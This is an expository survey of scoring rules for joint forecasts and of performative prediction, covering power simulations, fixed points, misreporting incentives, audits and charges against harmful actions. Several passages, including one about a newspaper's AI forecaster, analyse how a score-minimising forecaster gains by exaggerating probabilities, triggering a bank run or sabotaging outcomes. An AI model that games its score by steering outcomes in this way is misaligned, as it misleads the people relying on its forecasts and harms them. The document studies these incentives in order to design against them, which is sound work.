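Marcotte and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these scores. They built 19 pairs of true and false forecasts for between 16 and 4,096 quantities. Eleven pairs differ in the marginals, six in the correlations, and two in whether the outcomes form one cluster or two. For each pair they simulated an outcome and a set of scenarios from each forecast, recorded the difference in scores, and repeated this 1,000 times to estimate μ and σ. From these they computed the power for 30 observations and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

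To make the errors comparable, they adjusted each error's size until the log score detected it with a power of 0.8. The table gives the power of the other scores with the best number of scenarios, averaged over the different numbers of quantities. A score that is completely insensitive to an error would have a power of 0.05.

| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
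|---|---|---|---|---|
| All means wrong | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| All spreads wrong (two cases) | 0.45–0.52 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.31–0.64 |
| Skewness missing | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Equal correlations missing | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Equal correlations invented | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Correlations of alternating sign missing | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Correlations of alternating sign invented | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
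| Correlations within pairs missing | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Correlations within pairs invented | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Second cluster missing | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Second cluster invented | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The CRPS ignores correlations, so it probably gets 0.08 instead of 0.05 only because the table takes the best of several noisy estimates. The Dawid–Sebastiani score does best on most of the correlation errors, but those tests used normal distributions, which suit it. It fails on the clusters, where both forecasts have the same means and covariances. Even on normal data it falls well short of the log score, because the evaluator has to estimate the covariance matrix from the scenarios. When the forecast missed correlations that were all equal, the Dawid–Sebastiani score matched the log score only with 32 quantities and 16,384 scenarios.

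The power formula shows how many observations a weaker score needs to reach a power of 0.8:

| Power with 30 observations | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations needed for 0.80 | 1,400 | 200 | 70 | 30 |

A score with low power in this benchmark may still detect large errors. The log score gets better at detecting a shared correlation as the number of quantities grows, so to keep its power at 0.8, Marcotte and colleagues reduced the missing correlation from 0.21 with 16 quantities to 0.0012 with 4,096. When they kept 16 quantities and raised the correlation, every score except the CRPS approached a power of 1. For correlations of 0.4 or less, the variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores were clearly more powerful than the energy score.

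Power also depends on the number of scenarios. The CRPS and the energy score detected a wrong mean as well as the log score did when there were at most 32 quantities and at least 1,024 scenarios. Their power fell below 0.2 when there were fewer scenarios than quantities, and they would then have needed about 300 observations to match the log score. The variogram score's power to detect missing correlations depended less on the number of scenarios but was low throughout.

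Many published evaluations fall in the unreliable range. Marcotte and colleagues list standard datasets on which researchers compare forecasts of 240 to 60,000 quantities, using 100 to 1,000 scenarios and 5 to 57 observations. One electricity dataset covers 5,790 points in time, but researchers typically test on only seven forecast windows.

### Costly errors in solar forecasts

Marcotte and colleagues returned to the example of the solar plant manager to see whether the results apply to realistic data. They fitted a forecasting model to real solar data and treated its forecast as the truth. The forecast covers 9,864 quantities, one for each plant and each ten-minute step over 12 hours. They then introduced three errors and calculated how much profit the manager would lose by relying on each false forecast. The test used 30 observations and 100 scenarios.

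| Error | Lost profit | CRPS | Energy | Variogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all dependence | 2.3% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiply all outputs by 1.05 | 3.0% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Add 0.05 to all outputs | 5.1% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The log score detected all three errors with a power of 1, but each of the other scores missed at least one. The variogram score cannot detect the most expensive error because constant shifts do not affect it. The three errors were easier to detect than those in the benchmark, which may explain the perfect results for the missing dependence.

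The paper's appendix reports lower power for the same solar test. For example, when all outputs are multiplied by 1.05, power is 0.37 for the CRPS and 0.30 for the other two scores. The power formula gives these figures for 7 observations instead of 30, so the appendix may have used a shorter record. The appendix also repeats the test on air pollution and electricity use. When all dependence was removed from the forecast, the energy score's power was nearly 1 on the solar data, but 0.34 on air pollution and 0.35 on electricity use. The variogram score's power was 0.99 on the solar data, 0.30 on air pollution and 0.71 on electricity use.

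### Choosing a score

If the forecast has a joint density that the evaluator can compute, the log score is the natural choice. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no test between two fully specified distributions has more power than one based on their likelihoods, and the log score is built on the same quantity. Without a density, the choice depends mainly on how many quantities and scenarios there are:

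| Situation | Score for dependence |
|---|---|
| Many more scenarios than quantities, roughly normal outcomes | Dawid–Sebastiani |
| Up to about 30 quantities, at least 1,000 scenarios, other shapes | Energy, with the variogram score (p = ½) as a second check |
| More quantities than scenarios | Variogram (p = ½), plus scores for the totals or pairs that matter to the user |

These rules of thumb come from simulations, and the boundaries between the three situations are not sharp. In all three, the evaluator should also compute the CRPS for each quantity, because the variogram and energy scores can miss serious errors in the marginals. Ziel and Berk also recommend scoring pairs of neighbouring quantities separately, which shows where in a forecast the dependence is wrong.

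With only 30 observations, none of these scores reliably detects weak correlations. More observations always raise the power, whereas more scenarios help only up to a limit. But scenarios are often easier to produce, so Marcotte and colleagues recommend increasing both. They also found that a faster version of the energy score, which uses each scenario only once when estimating the spread, was about as reliable as the full calculation. An evaluator can therefore use many more scenarios in the same computing time.

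She can also measure the power for her own problem before comparing any forecasts, by adapting the solar test:

1. Treat one of the available forecasts as the truth, and draw an outcome and a set of scenarios from it.
2. Make a false forecast from a separate set of scenarios by shuffling each quantity's values among them. This removes the dependence but keeps the marginals.
3. Score both forecasts on the outcome and record the difference.
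4. Repeat this about 1,000 times, calculate μ and σ, and put them into the power formula with the number of real observations.

If those observations come from overlapping periods, they contain less information than the same number of independent observations, and the formula will overstate the power. If the power is low, similar scores on the real data are not evidence that two forecasts have equally good correlations.

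## A public forecast that changes the outcome it predicts

Strictly proper scoring rules no longer guarantee honest forecasts when people act on a forecast and so change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. If a traffic service predicts that a route will be quiet, drivers switch to it and make it busy. If a video site displays a video prominently because it predicts that a visitor will like it, the visitor is more likely to watch it.

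A forecast is *performative* if publishing it changes the probabilities of what it predicts. The *response function* f maps each published forecast p to the distribution f(p) that outcomes then follow. A *fixed point* is a forecast that is true once published, so that f(p) = p. The *optimal report* is the forecast with the lowest expected penalty S(p, f(p)), which takes the forecast's own influence into account. If nobody reacts to the forecast, f is constant, and under a strictly proper rule the optimal report is the fixed point. When the forecast does influence outcomes, the two usually differ.

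### Whether a public forecast can come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. The sociologist Robert Merton later popularised the term *self-fulfilling prophecy*. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) gives his definition as a belief that is false at first but changes people's behaviour so that it comes true. A prophecy that instead prevents the outcome it predicts is called self-defeating.

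In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied to Morgenstern with a short argument. Plotted over forecasts from 0 to 1, the curve of f starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If f is continuous, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point equals the probability that results from publishing it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to joint forecasts.

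Continuity is a restrictive assumption, and *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think it rarely holds in social life. It fails, for example, if every driver avoids a road once the forecast probability of a jam reaches one half, and nobody avoids it below that. Any forecast below one half then guarantees a jam and any other forecast prevents one, so no fixed point exists.

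Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoids this problem by letting the forecaster randomise. On this road, she could say 0.49 on half the days and 0.51 on the others, and jams would occur half the time, matching her average forecast. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can learn from data to pass a wide range of such checks, even if f jumps. He also shows that forecasts can pass them and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, a forecaster may always say one half about an event, and that forecast may make the event's probability one half, when a different forecast would have made the event nearly certain.

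These results show that true public forecasts exist. They don't show that a forecaster who wants a low penalty will choose one.

### The honest report and the best report

Suppose an event has probability f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p after a forecast of p. The only fixed point is p = 0.6. The table splits the expected Brier penalty into the entropy of the event and the divergence caused by misreporting.

| Report | True probability afterwards | Entropy | Divergence | Expected penalty |
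|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (fixed point) | 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0 | 0.2400 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.2304 | 0.0036 | 0.2340 |
| 0.8 (optimal) | 0.68 | 0.2176 | 0.0144 | 0.2320 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.2016 | 0.0324 | 0.2340 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.1824 | 0.0576 | 0.2400 |

The forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by saying 0.8, which makes the true probability 0.68. Her forecast is 0.12 too high, but the penalty this adds is smaller than the reduction she gets from making the event more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use *learning* for lowering a penalty through a more accurate forecast and *steering* for lowering it through a more predictable event.

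*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an online post that preceded the main paper on this problem, explains the incentive by comparing the forecaster to a trader. Someone who has bought many shares that pay out if an event happens wants it to happen, and may buy more at a small loss if the purchase makes the event more likely. The forecaster who reports 0.6 has a similar stake, because her penalty is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Raising her report by a small amount d makes the event more likely by 0.4d, which lowers her expected penalty by about 0.2 × 0.4d = 0.08d. The misreport itself raises her expected penalty only in proportion to d², so a small enough exaggeration improves her expected score.

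If the forecast is self-defeating, the incentive reverses. With f(p) = 0.84 − 0.4p, the fixed point is again 0.6, but the best report is 0.578, which makes the true probability 0.609. She understates the probability to make the event more likely.

The main paper is by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They treat fixed points as the standard of honesty, because readers can rely on a stated probability only if it is close to the true one. One of their examples is a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

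f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. An honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.24 at 0.6 and 0.09 at each of the other two. If she could choose among them, she would avoid 0.6, but the score gives her no reason to prefer the forecast under which the bank probably survives.

She can do better than any of them by being dishonest. If she says that a run is certain, its probability becomes 0.946 and her expected penalty falls to 0.054. If she says that a run is impossible, her expected penalty is 0.081. Under the log score, where a claim of certainty risks an infinite penalty, her best report is about 0.97, which makes the probability of a run 0.94. Both rules therefore reward her for causing a run.

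Economists dispute how often forecasts cause real crises. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) lists economists who argue that currency and debt crises can be self-fulfilling, but it also cites Paul Krugman, who thinks it is very difficult to tell a crisis that need not have happened from one that reasonable fears about the future made inevitable. An evaluator who tries to estimate f has the same difficulty, because she sees only what followed the published forecast, not what would have followed a different one.

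### The same incentive on two roads

Consider again the two roads whose jams have a correlation of 0.8. Write p* for the true distribution from before, and suppose that a published forecast pulls each of the four probabilities a tenth of the way towards its stated value:

f(p) = 0.9p* + 0.1p.

The only fixed point is p*. The figures that follow are new arithmetic and don't come from a published paper. Under the joint Brier score, the expected penalty is

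Σ p_j² − 2 Σ p_j f_j(p) + 1 = 0.8 Σ p_j² − 1.8 Σ p_j p*_j + 1.

Minimising this over forecasts that add up to 1 gives p_j = 1.125p*_j − 0.03125.

| | Both jam | Only north | Only south | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Optimal report | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.90 |
| Truth after the optimal report | 0.4525 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.4525 | 0.81 |

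The forecaster states a correlation of 0.90, which makes the actual correlation 0.81 and lowers her expected penalty from 0.590 to 0.588. The gain is tiny for such a large distortion, so a person might never notice the opportunity, but a computer that minimises the penalty could find it.

Each road's marginal probability of a jam remains exactly one half, both in the report and in reality, so an evaluator who checks each road separately will find nothing wrong, however long she keeps records. She has to check a quantity that depends on both roads, such as how often exactly one of them jams. The forecaster says this will happen on 5% of mornings, but it happens on 9.5%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 200 mornings.

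Under the log score, the optimal report exaggerates the correlation less. With the same influence, it gives "both" and "neither" a probability of 0.46 each, which implies a correlation of 0.84 when the true one is 0.804. If the forecaster's influence is self-defeating, she understates the correlation instead. For example, if publishing p pushes each probability away from its stated value by a twentieth of the gap between that value and p*, her best report under the Brier score has a correlation of 0.76 when the true one is 0.80.

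### Why honest reports are almost never optimal

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule removes the problem entirely. For any such rule, and any forecast p* that gives every outcome positive probability, there is a response function whose only fixed point is p* but under which a different report is optimal.

The proof starts with a world where the outcome probabilities always match the forecast. There, some forecast more extreme than p* gets a lower penalty than p* does. The proof then adds a slight pull towards p*, which makes p* the only fixed point. If the pull is weak enough, the penalties hardly change, and the more extreme forecast still gets a lower penalty. The example with f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p has the same form, with a stronger pull towards 0.6.

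One could still hope that such cases are rare. For a single event, the representation theorem gives the expected penalty as

S(p, f(p)) = H(p) + h(p)(f(p) − p),

where H is the entropy and h its slope. At an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative is zero. The terms in h(p) alone cancel, which leaves

p − f(p) = f′(p) · h(p)/h′(p).

The report is therefore honest only if a small change in the forecast would have no effect (f′(p) = 0) or the forecaster has no stake in the outcome (h(p) = 0). Under the Brier score, h(p) = 0 only at p = 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the probability that the report is honest is zero. They prove the same for any number of outcomes.

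The result doesn't cover forecasts that assign an outcome zero probability. If forecasting an event with certainty makes it certain, that forecast is a fixed point with a Brier penalty of zero, the lowest possible.

### How large the error can be

The same equation shows what determines the size of the error. It grows with f′(p), the strength of the influence, and with h(p), the forecaster's stake. It shrinks as h′(p), the curvature of the entropy, grows, because a more sharply curved entropy makes misreporting more expensive. For the Brier score the equation becomes

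p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½),

which gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 in the first example.

If the slope of f stays between −L and L, the error is at most L/2 under the Brier score. The earlier post gives a limit of about 0.22L for the log score. In the first example, the best report under the log score is 0.73 and the resulting true probability is 0.65, an error of 0.08 compared with 0.12 under the Brier score. For more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues measure the error as the straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities. Under the Brier score, this error is at most L times the distance between the report and the uniform distribution, so the limit is highest for confident forecasts.

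An optimal report can also be nearly accurate yet far from any fixed point. If L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and its distance from the report is at most the report's error divided by 1 − L. This bound becomes useless as L approaches 1. For example, suppose f starts at 0.024, rises with slope 0.97 until it reaches 0.8, and then stays there. Its fixed point is 0.8, where the expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If the forecaster reports 0 instead, the event's probability is only 0.024, and her expected penalty is also 0.024. Readers get a nearly accurate forecast, but an event that would probably have happened had she reported 0.8 almost certainly won't.

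### Rules that reduce the error for one event

The error depends on the ratio h(p)/h′(p), which the designer of the score controls. Oesterheld and colleagues choose an entropy that makes this ratio small everywhere:

H(p) = −e^(Kp)/K.

Both h and h′ are then multiples of e^(Kp), and the ratio h/h′ is 1/K. The error can't exceed L/K, so the designer can make the error as small as she likes by raising K. In the first example, K = 40 limits the error to 0.01. The optimal report falls from 0.8 to 0.617, and the true probability is then 0.607.

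The drawback is that the stakes become extremely uneven. With K = 40, a small misreport near two thirds lowers the forecaster's expected score nearly 800 times as much as an equal one near one half. A misreport near 0.9 lowers it about 80 trillion times as much as an equal one near 0.1. A person would have little reason to think carefully about the low-stakes events, and Oesterheld and colleagues expect that an AI system trained on such a score could be much worse at predicting them.

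They also prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect once the permitted error is small. Their lower bound on the unevenness is loose. For L = 0.4 and an error of 0.01, it is too weak to be useful for probabilities between one quarter and three quarters. For an error of 0.001, however, the rule must penalize a small misreport somewhere in that range at least 3.7 million times as heavily as an equal one elsewhere in it.

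Exponential rules also give the forecaster a preference about what happens. H falls steadily as p rises, so among honest forecasts she prefers the one that makes the event most likely. She would choose the fixed point near 0.9 if the newspaper applied the rule to the probability of a bank run, and the one near 0.1 if it applied the rule to the probability that the bank survives. The newspaper can exploit this preference only if it knows in advance which outcome is better, and the forecaster is then no longer neutral.

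### Why the repair fails for joint forecasts

With more than two outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function of a given strength L. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for weak influence, the smallest error a designer can guarantee is at least proportional to L.

The reason is that forecasts of one event lie on a line, so a misreport can only move up or down it. Forecasts over three outcomes fill a triangle, and the entropy forms a hill above it. This lets the forecaster misreport sideways, along a contour where the entropy is constant. Her expected penalty is the height of a plane, measured above the true distribution. The plane touches the hill at her report and is level in the direction of the contour, so a small sideways misreport adds almost nothing to her expected penalty.

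If sideways misreports push the true distribution downhill, towards more predictable outcomes, her expected penalty falls because the plane slopes down in that direction. A designer can't rule this out by making the contours bend sharply, because the proof shows that every strictly concave hill has some stretch of contour straight enough for such a misreport to lower her expected penalty.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove the impossibility result for three outcomes. The proof extends to four because a rule for four outcomes must also work when one of them is impossible. A joint forecast of two yes-or-no events has four outcomes, so the result applies to it, even though each event on its own could be scored with an exponential rule.

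Some rules may be much better than the Brier score. The error proved unavoidable is only about 0.013L when L is small, whereas the limit for the Brier score with three outcomes is about 0.82L.

### Whether a restricted influence escapes the result

The proof relies on a kind of influence where misreporting in one direction moves the true probabilities in another. A designer who could rule out such influence might do better. The two calculations below are also new.

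The earlier response function, f(p) = (1 − a)p* + ap, has no crosswise influence, because each probability responds only to its own stated value. Suppose the traffic office knows that the influence takes this form and has an upper limit for a, but doesn't know p*. It can select three of the four cases and define

H(p) = −(e^(Kp₁) + e^(Kp₂) + e^(Kp₃))/K.

H is strictly concave, so the rule is strictly proper. The calculation for a single event applies to each of the three cases separately. The forecaster overstates the probability of each by a/K and understates that of the fourth by 3a/K. If the fourth case has too little probability for this, no error exceeds 3a/K. The office can make all four errors as small as it likes by raising K, so the impossibility result does not hold when influence is restricted in this way.

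In practice, this workaround makes the score penalize equal misstatements very unequally. With a = 0.1 and K = 10, the errors are 0.01 and 0.03, but a small misstatement of "both" is penalized about 55 times as heavily as an equal misstatement of "only north". The stated correlation is 0.76 and the true one is 0.80, which is no better than under the ordinary log score. Reducing the errors to a tenth of this size requires K = 100, which raises the ratio from 55 to more than 10¹⁷.

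Real influence is probably not so simple either. A warning about the north road may send drivers to the south road, so the stated probability for one road affects the other. As a simplified example, suppose both roads always have a one-half chance of a jam, but the covariance rises by 0.005 for every 0.1 that the forecaster adds to the stated probability for the north road. Measured by L, this influence is as strong as in the earlier example. Under the joint Brier score, her best report now gives the north road a 54% chance of a jam, although the true chance is still 50%. The exaggeration raises the correlation between the roads from 0.80 to 0.808, which makes their joint outcome more predictable.

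In this case checking the marginals would reveal the error, even though the forecaster gained only a change in the dependence between the outcomes. The evaluator therefore can't tell where to look for misreporting unless she knows how people react to the forecast. To use a special rule safely, she would need to know this before the first forecast appears.

### How large the errors are in simulations

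The theorems give worst cases, so Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated typical ones under the Brier score. For a single event, they used straight-line response functions with slopes between 0 and 1. When the slope was at most 0.5, the largest error over all positions of the fixed point matched the theoretical limit. At higher slopes it fell below the limit, because the response function comes closer to making every forecast true and because reports can't go below 0 or above 1. In the earlier post, the same test with the log score gave errors of up to about 5 percentage points at a slope of one quarter.

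They generated 1,000 random response functions for the case of five outcomes. Each function assigns a randomly chosen distribution to each of the five forecasts that treat one outcome as certain, and mixes these distributions in proportion to the forecaster's stated probabilities. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, which left 948.

| | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
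|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from report to truth | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Distance from report to fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

Overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by the same amount gives a distance of 0.100. Half of the errors were smaller than 0.076. On average, the general limit based on L exceeded the actual error by 0.404, while the tighter limit, which also uses the report's distance from the uniform distribution, exceeded it by only 0.064.

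The error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from the uniform distribution (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31). This fits the stakes explanation, because a forecaster whose honest report is already confident gains more from pushing it further.

These averages describe forecasts that strongly influence their outcomes. The line that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted to their data implies that L averaged about 0.56, and in their model only the forecast affects the probabilities. A weather or election forecast probably moves its outcome much less. The simulations also assume that the forecaster knows f exactly and finds the best report. Some training methods reach fixed points instead, because they hold f(p) constant while adjusting p.

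### Punishing misreports after an audit

If the score can't ensure honesty, someone could audit the forecaster. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives the example of a financial institution that misreports an economic figure and then has to hand over its documents. In the paper's model, the forecaster should report r, the probability the event would have had without the forecast. She receives an extra penalty if an audit finds that she reported something else, and the audit is more likely to detect larger misreports.

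Chan shows that, for any r other than 0, one half and 1, no finite audit penalty makes honesty optimal under a strictly proper rule. He assumes that the expected audit penalty is smooth and has its minimum at the honest report. Close to that minimum it is almost flat, while the gain from exaggeration begins at once. In the first example, which matches Chan's model with r = 0.6, let the expected audit penalty be A/2 times the squared misreport. His formula then gives a best report of

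0.6 + 0.08/(A + 0.4).

Without audits this is 0.8, as before. With A = 1 it is 0.657, and it takes A = 7.6 to bring it within 0.01 of the honest report. Audits can therefore make the forecaster almost honest, but only if the audits' expected penalty is nearly four times the Brier score's own penalty for the same misreport.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the expected audit penalty is smooth. If it were instead proportional to the size of the misreport, it would rise at a constant rate from the honest report. In this example, a penalty of 0.08 per unit of misreport would cancel the gain and make honesty exactly optimal. Chan's proof doesn't apply to such penalties, but an auditor would need to detect very small misreports to impose them.

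His own solution is to drop the strictly proper rule and pay the forecaster a fixed amount. The audit is then the only thing she can affect, so she does best to report r.

However, reporting r isn't always honest in the fixed-point sense. Chan also considers forecasts that make an event less predictable, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because a forecast says she will almost certainly win. If her chance of winning is 0.9 without a forecast, his formula for this case gives 0.644 once the forecaster announces 0.9. The forecaster would pass the audit even though the forecast was about 26 percentage points too high.

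Chan acknowledges other limits. An auditor has to know something about r to recognise a misreport, and an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true one. It is also unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm. His model assumes the forecaster already knows r, so it doesn't address how to reward her for the work of finding it out.

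## A forecaster who can act on the events

A forecaster who can influence an event only through the forecast she publishes usually has to misstate the probability to lower her penalty. If she can also act on the event directly, she can change its probability first and then report the new one honestly. For example, the forecaster at the traffic office might also be the engineer who decides how to wire the traffic lights.

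### Honest forecasts of altered events

An honest forecaster's expected penalty is the entropy H(q) of the true distribution. If she can choose among several actions, each leading to a different distribution q, she gets the best expected score by taking the action with the lowest H(q) and then reporting that q.

Suppose a product has a 60% chance of shipping on time. An honest forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.24. She can reduce it to 0.09 by raising the chance to 90% or by lowering it to 10%. Since both give the same expected penalty, her choice depends on which is easier, and it is usually easier to make a project fail than succeed.

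An evaluator who compares the forecaster's predictions with the outcomes will find nothing wrong, because events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time and her average penalty is low. Oesterheld and colleagues call an incentive to bring about low-entropy outcomes undesirable even if the predictions are approximately accurate. The evaluator would have to know how likely the event was before the forecaster intervened to notice her influence.

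### Why a joint score rewards links between events

With a joint forecast, the forecaster can also gain by changing how the events depend on each other. The argument and figures that follow are new and don't come from a published paper.

Let q be the true joint distribution, and let v be a change that moves probability between combinations of events but leaves every marginal as it was. Suppose both q + v and q − v are possible distributions. The entropy of a strictly proper rule is strictly concave, so

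H(q) > ½ H(q + v) + ½ H(q − v).

At least one of the two new distributions therefore has lower entropy than q. A forecaster who can move in that direction lowers her expected penalty, although each event is as likely as before. The exceptions are distributions that cannot be moved in both directions, such as perfect correlation.

If the evaluator instead adds up separate scores for each event, all three distributions have the same entropy, and the forecaster can gain by changing the marginals but not by changing the dependence.

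Suppose the lights on each road depend on a controller that fails on half of all mornings, and a failure always causes a jam. With separate controllers, the jams are independent. If the engineer connects both roads to one controller, either both roads jam or neither does. She still can't tell which mornings will have jams, and each road still jams half the time. The table gives the expected penalty of an honest forecast for these two cases and for two others with weaker links between the roads.

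| Score | Correlation 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | Gain from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint log | 1.386 | 1.255 | 1.018 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Joint Brier | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Energy | 0.427 | 0.408 | 0.380 | 0.354 | 0.073 |
| Variogram | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Separate Brier scores, added up | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

The variogram score isn't strictly proper, but it responds to dependence and so creates the same incentive here.

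Under the joint Brier score, a correlation of r between two events lowers the expected penalty by r²/4, so the incentive to strengthen a correlation is greatest when the events are already closely linked. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.1 lowers the expected penalty by 0.0025, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by 0.0425, which is 17 times as much.

In this example, negative correlations give the same figures as positive ones. The forecaster does equally well if exactly one road jams every morning, which always leaves drivers a clear route, or if both roads jam on half of all mornings, which leaves drivers no clear route on those days. The scores don't measure this difference, though it may be all that drivers care about.

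When events are rare, both scores reward a forecaster more for making them happen together than for keeping them apart, which can be harmful. Suppose a main road and its backup have separate controllers, each of which fails on only 10% of mornings. Connecting both roads to one controller raises the chance that both jam from 1% to 10%. It also lowers the honest forecaster's expected log penalty from 0.650 to 0.325 and her expected joint Brier penalty from 0.328 to 0.180. If she instead arranges for the two failures never to coincide, her expected log penalty falls only to 0.639, and her expected Brier penalty rises to 0.340.

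The designer can't remove this incentive just by choosing a different strictly proper rule. When each road jams half the time, a forecaster who reports the roads as independent gets the same penalty for all four possible outcomes, so linking the roads doesn't change her expected score. An honest forecaster's gain from creating a link therefore equals her lead over a rival who doesn't know about it. At a correlation of 0.8, the gain and the lead are both 0.368 under the log score. A rule that rewards knowledge of this link therefore gives the same reward for creating it.

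For numerical quantities, the size of the incentive varies greatly between scores. If two delays are standard normal, moving from independence to perfect correlation lowers the expected energy score only from 0.886 to 0.798. Halving the spread of both delays would lower it to 0.443, so the forecaster gains more by making the delays less variable than by correlating them. The expected Dawid–Sebastiani score, by contrast, falls without limit as the correlation approaches 1. It is 2 under independence, −1.92 at a correlation of 0.99 and −4.22 at 0.999. The expected log score also falls without limit, but half as fast.

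### Charging for harmful outcomes

A prediction market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may give someone a reason to carry one out, and a company's internal market on a product launch may reward sabotage. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) use these examples in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* to introduce *principal-aligned* mechanisms, which never reward actions that harm the person who pays for the forecast. They characterise all the proper scoring rules with this property.

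One way to reduce the incentive is to add a charge that depends only on the outcome. Because the forecaster's report doesn't affect the charge, the rule remains strictly proper. For example, the traffic office could use the joint Brier score and charge the engineer k whenever both roads jam. If each road jams half the time and both jam with probability c, her expected penalty is

1 − 2c² − 2(½ − c)² + kc.

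Its slope is 2 − 8c + k, which is lowest when c is at its maximum of ½. With k = 2, the slope is never negative, so she can't gain by making joint jams more likely. She now does best by making sure the roads never jam together.

*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) applies this idea to the workplace. A worker tells a manager what he knows about a task, the manager forecasts how long it will take, and the worker then does it. If the company scores them only on accuracy, the worker may slow down to match the forecast. The two may even agree in advance to forecast more time than the task needs.

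Suppose the penalty is the squared error in days. If the manager forecasts 8 days and the worker finishes in 5, the worker can reduce the penalty from 9 to 0 by waiting three days to report that he has finished. The remedy is to add a charge for each day the task takes. If no task may take longer than 10 days, a charge of 20 per day is enough, because waiting another day can never reduce the squared error by more than that. In this example, waiting would reduce the squared error by 9 but add 60 in charges. Bacon and colleagues show that rules of this kind encourage both the manager and the worker to be honest, and the worker to do his best, even if the two collude. However, the rules elicit only the average completion time, not its whole distribution.

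For joint forecasts, no scoring penalty deters every harmful action. Suppose the traffic office is equally unhappy with a jam on the north road alone and a jam on the south road alone. The engineer can then change which road jams without changing how well off the office is on average. Some of these changes make the outcome more predictable, which lowers her penalty. She can add a very small amount of harm to one of them and still get a lower penalty than if she had done nothing.

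The same argument works whenever there are more than two outcomes, because some distributions are then equally good for the user but have different entropies. The charge can't remove these differences everywhere, because it adds only a linear term to a strictly concave function. To avoid the problem completely, a rule would need an entropy that depends only on how well off the user expects to be, and such a rule can't be strictly proper for a joint forecast.

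This argument assumes that the forecaster can change the probabilities in any way she likes. If she has only a few possible actions, a suitable charge may deter all the harmful ones. Shi and colleagues also study limits on what forecasters can do and uncertainty about what the user wants, and find a wider range of aligned rules.

Shi and colleagues show that with n forecasters, an aligned mechanism may cost the sponsor on the order of n times as much as one that ignores the risk of harmful actions. This is likely because each forecaster could do harm, so each needs a stake in a good outcome. Most payments cancel in Hanson's market, but the total cost of these stakes would grow with the number of forecasters.

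### Traders who decide the outcome

A trader in Hanson's market has a different incentive from a lone forecaster. If the market's forecast is m and the true distribution is q, her expected gain from an honest report is proportional to the divergence D(m, q). She therefore profits from making the true distribution differ from the market's forecast, whether or not this makes the outcome more predictable.

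Suppose a log market with b = 1 gives a product a 95% chance of shipping on time. A trader who can guarantee that it ships on time gains only 0.05, while one who can guarantee that it doesn't gains 3.00. The gain from forcing the less likely outcome grows as the market becomes more confident. A lone forecaster who started from a true probability of 95% would gain 0.20 by guaranteeing either outcome.

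Traders can also profit by changing the dependence between events. Suppose two events each have an even chance and a dealer treats them as independent. A contract that pays 1 if both happen then costs 0.25. A trader who makes the events always occur together, without changing either one's chance, raises the contract's value to 0.50. The prices of the single events remain correct, so the dealer can't detect the change from them.

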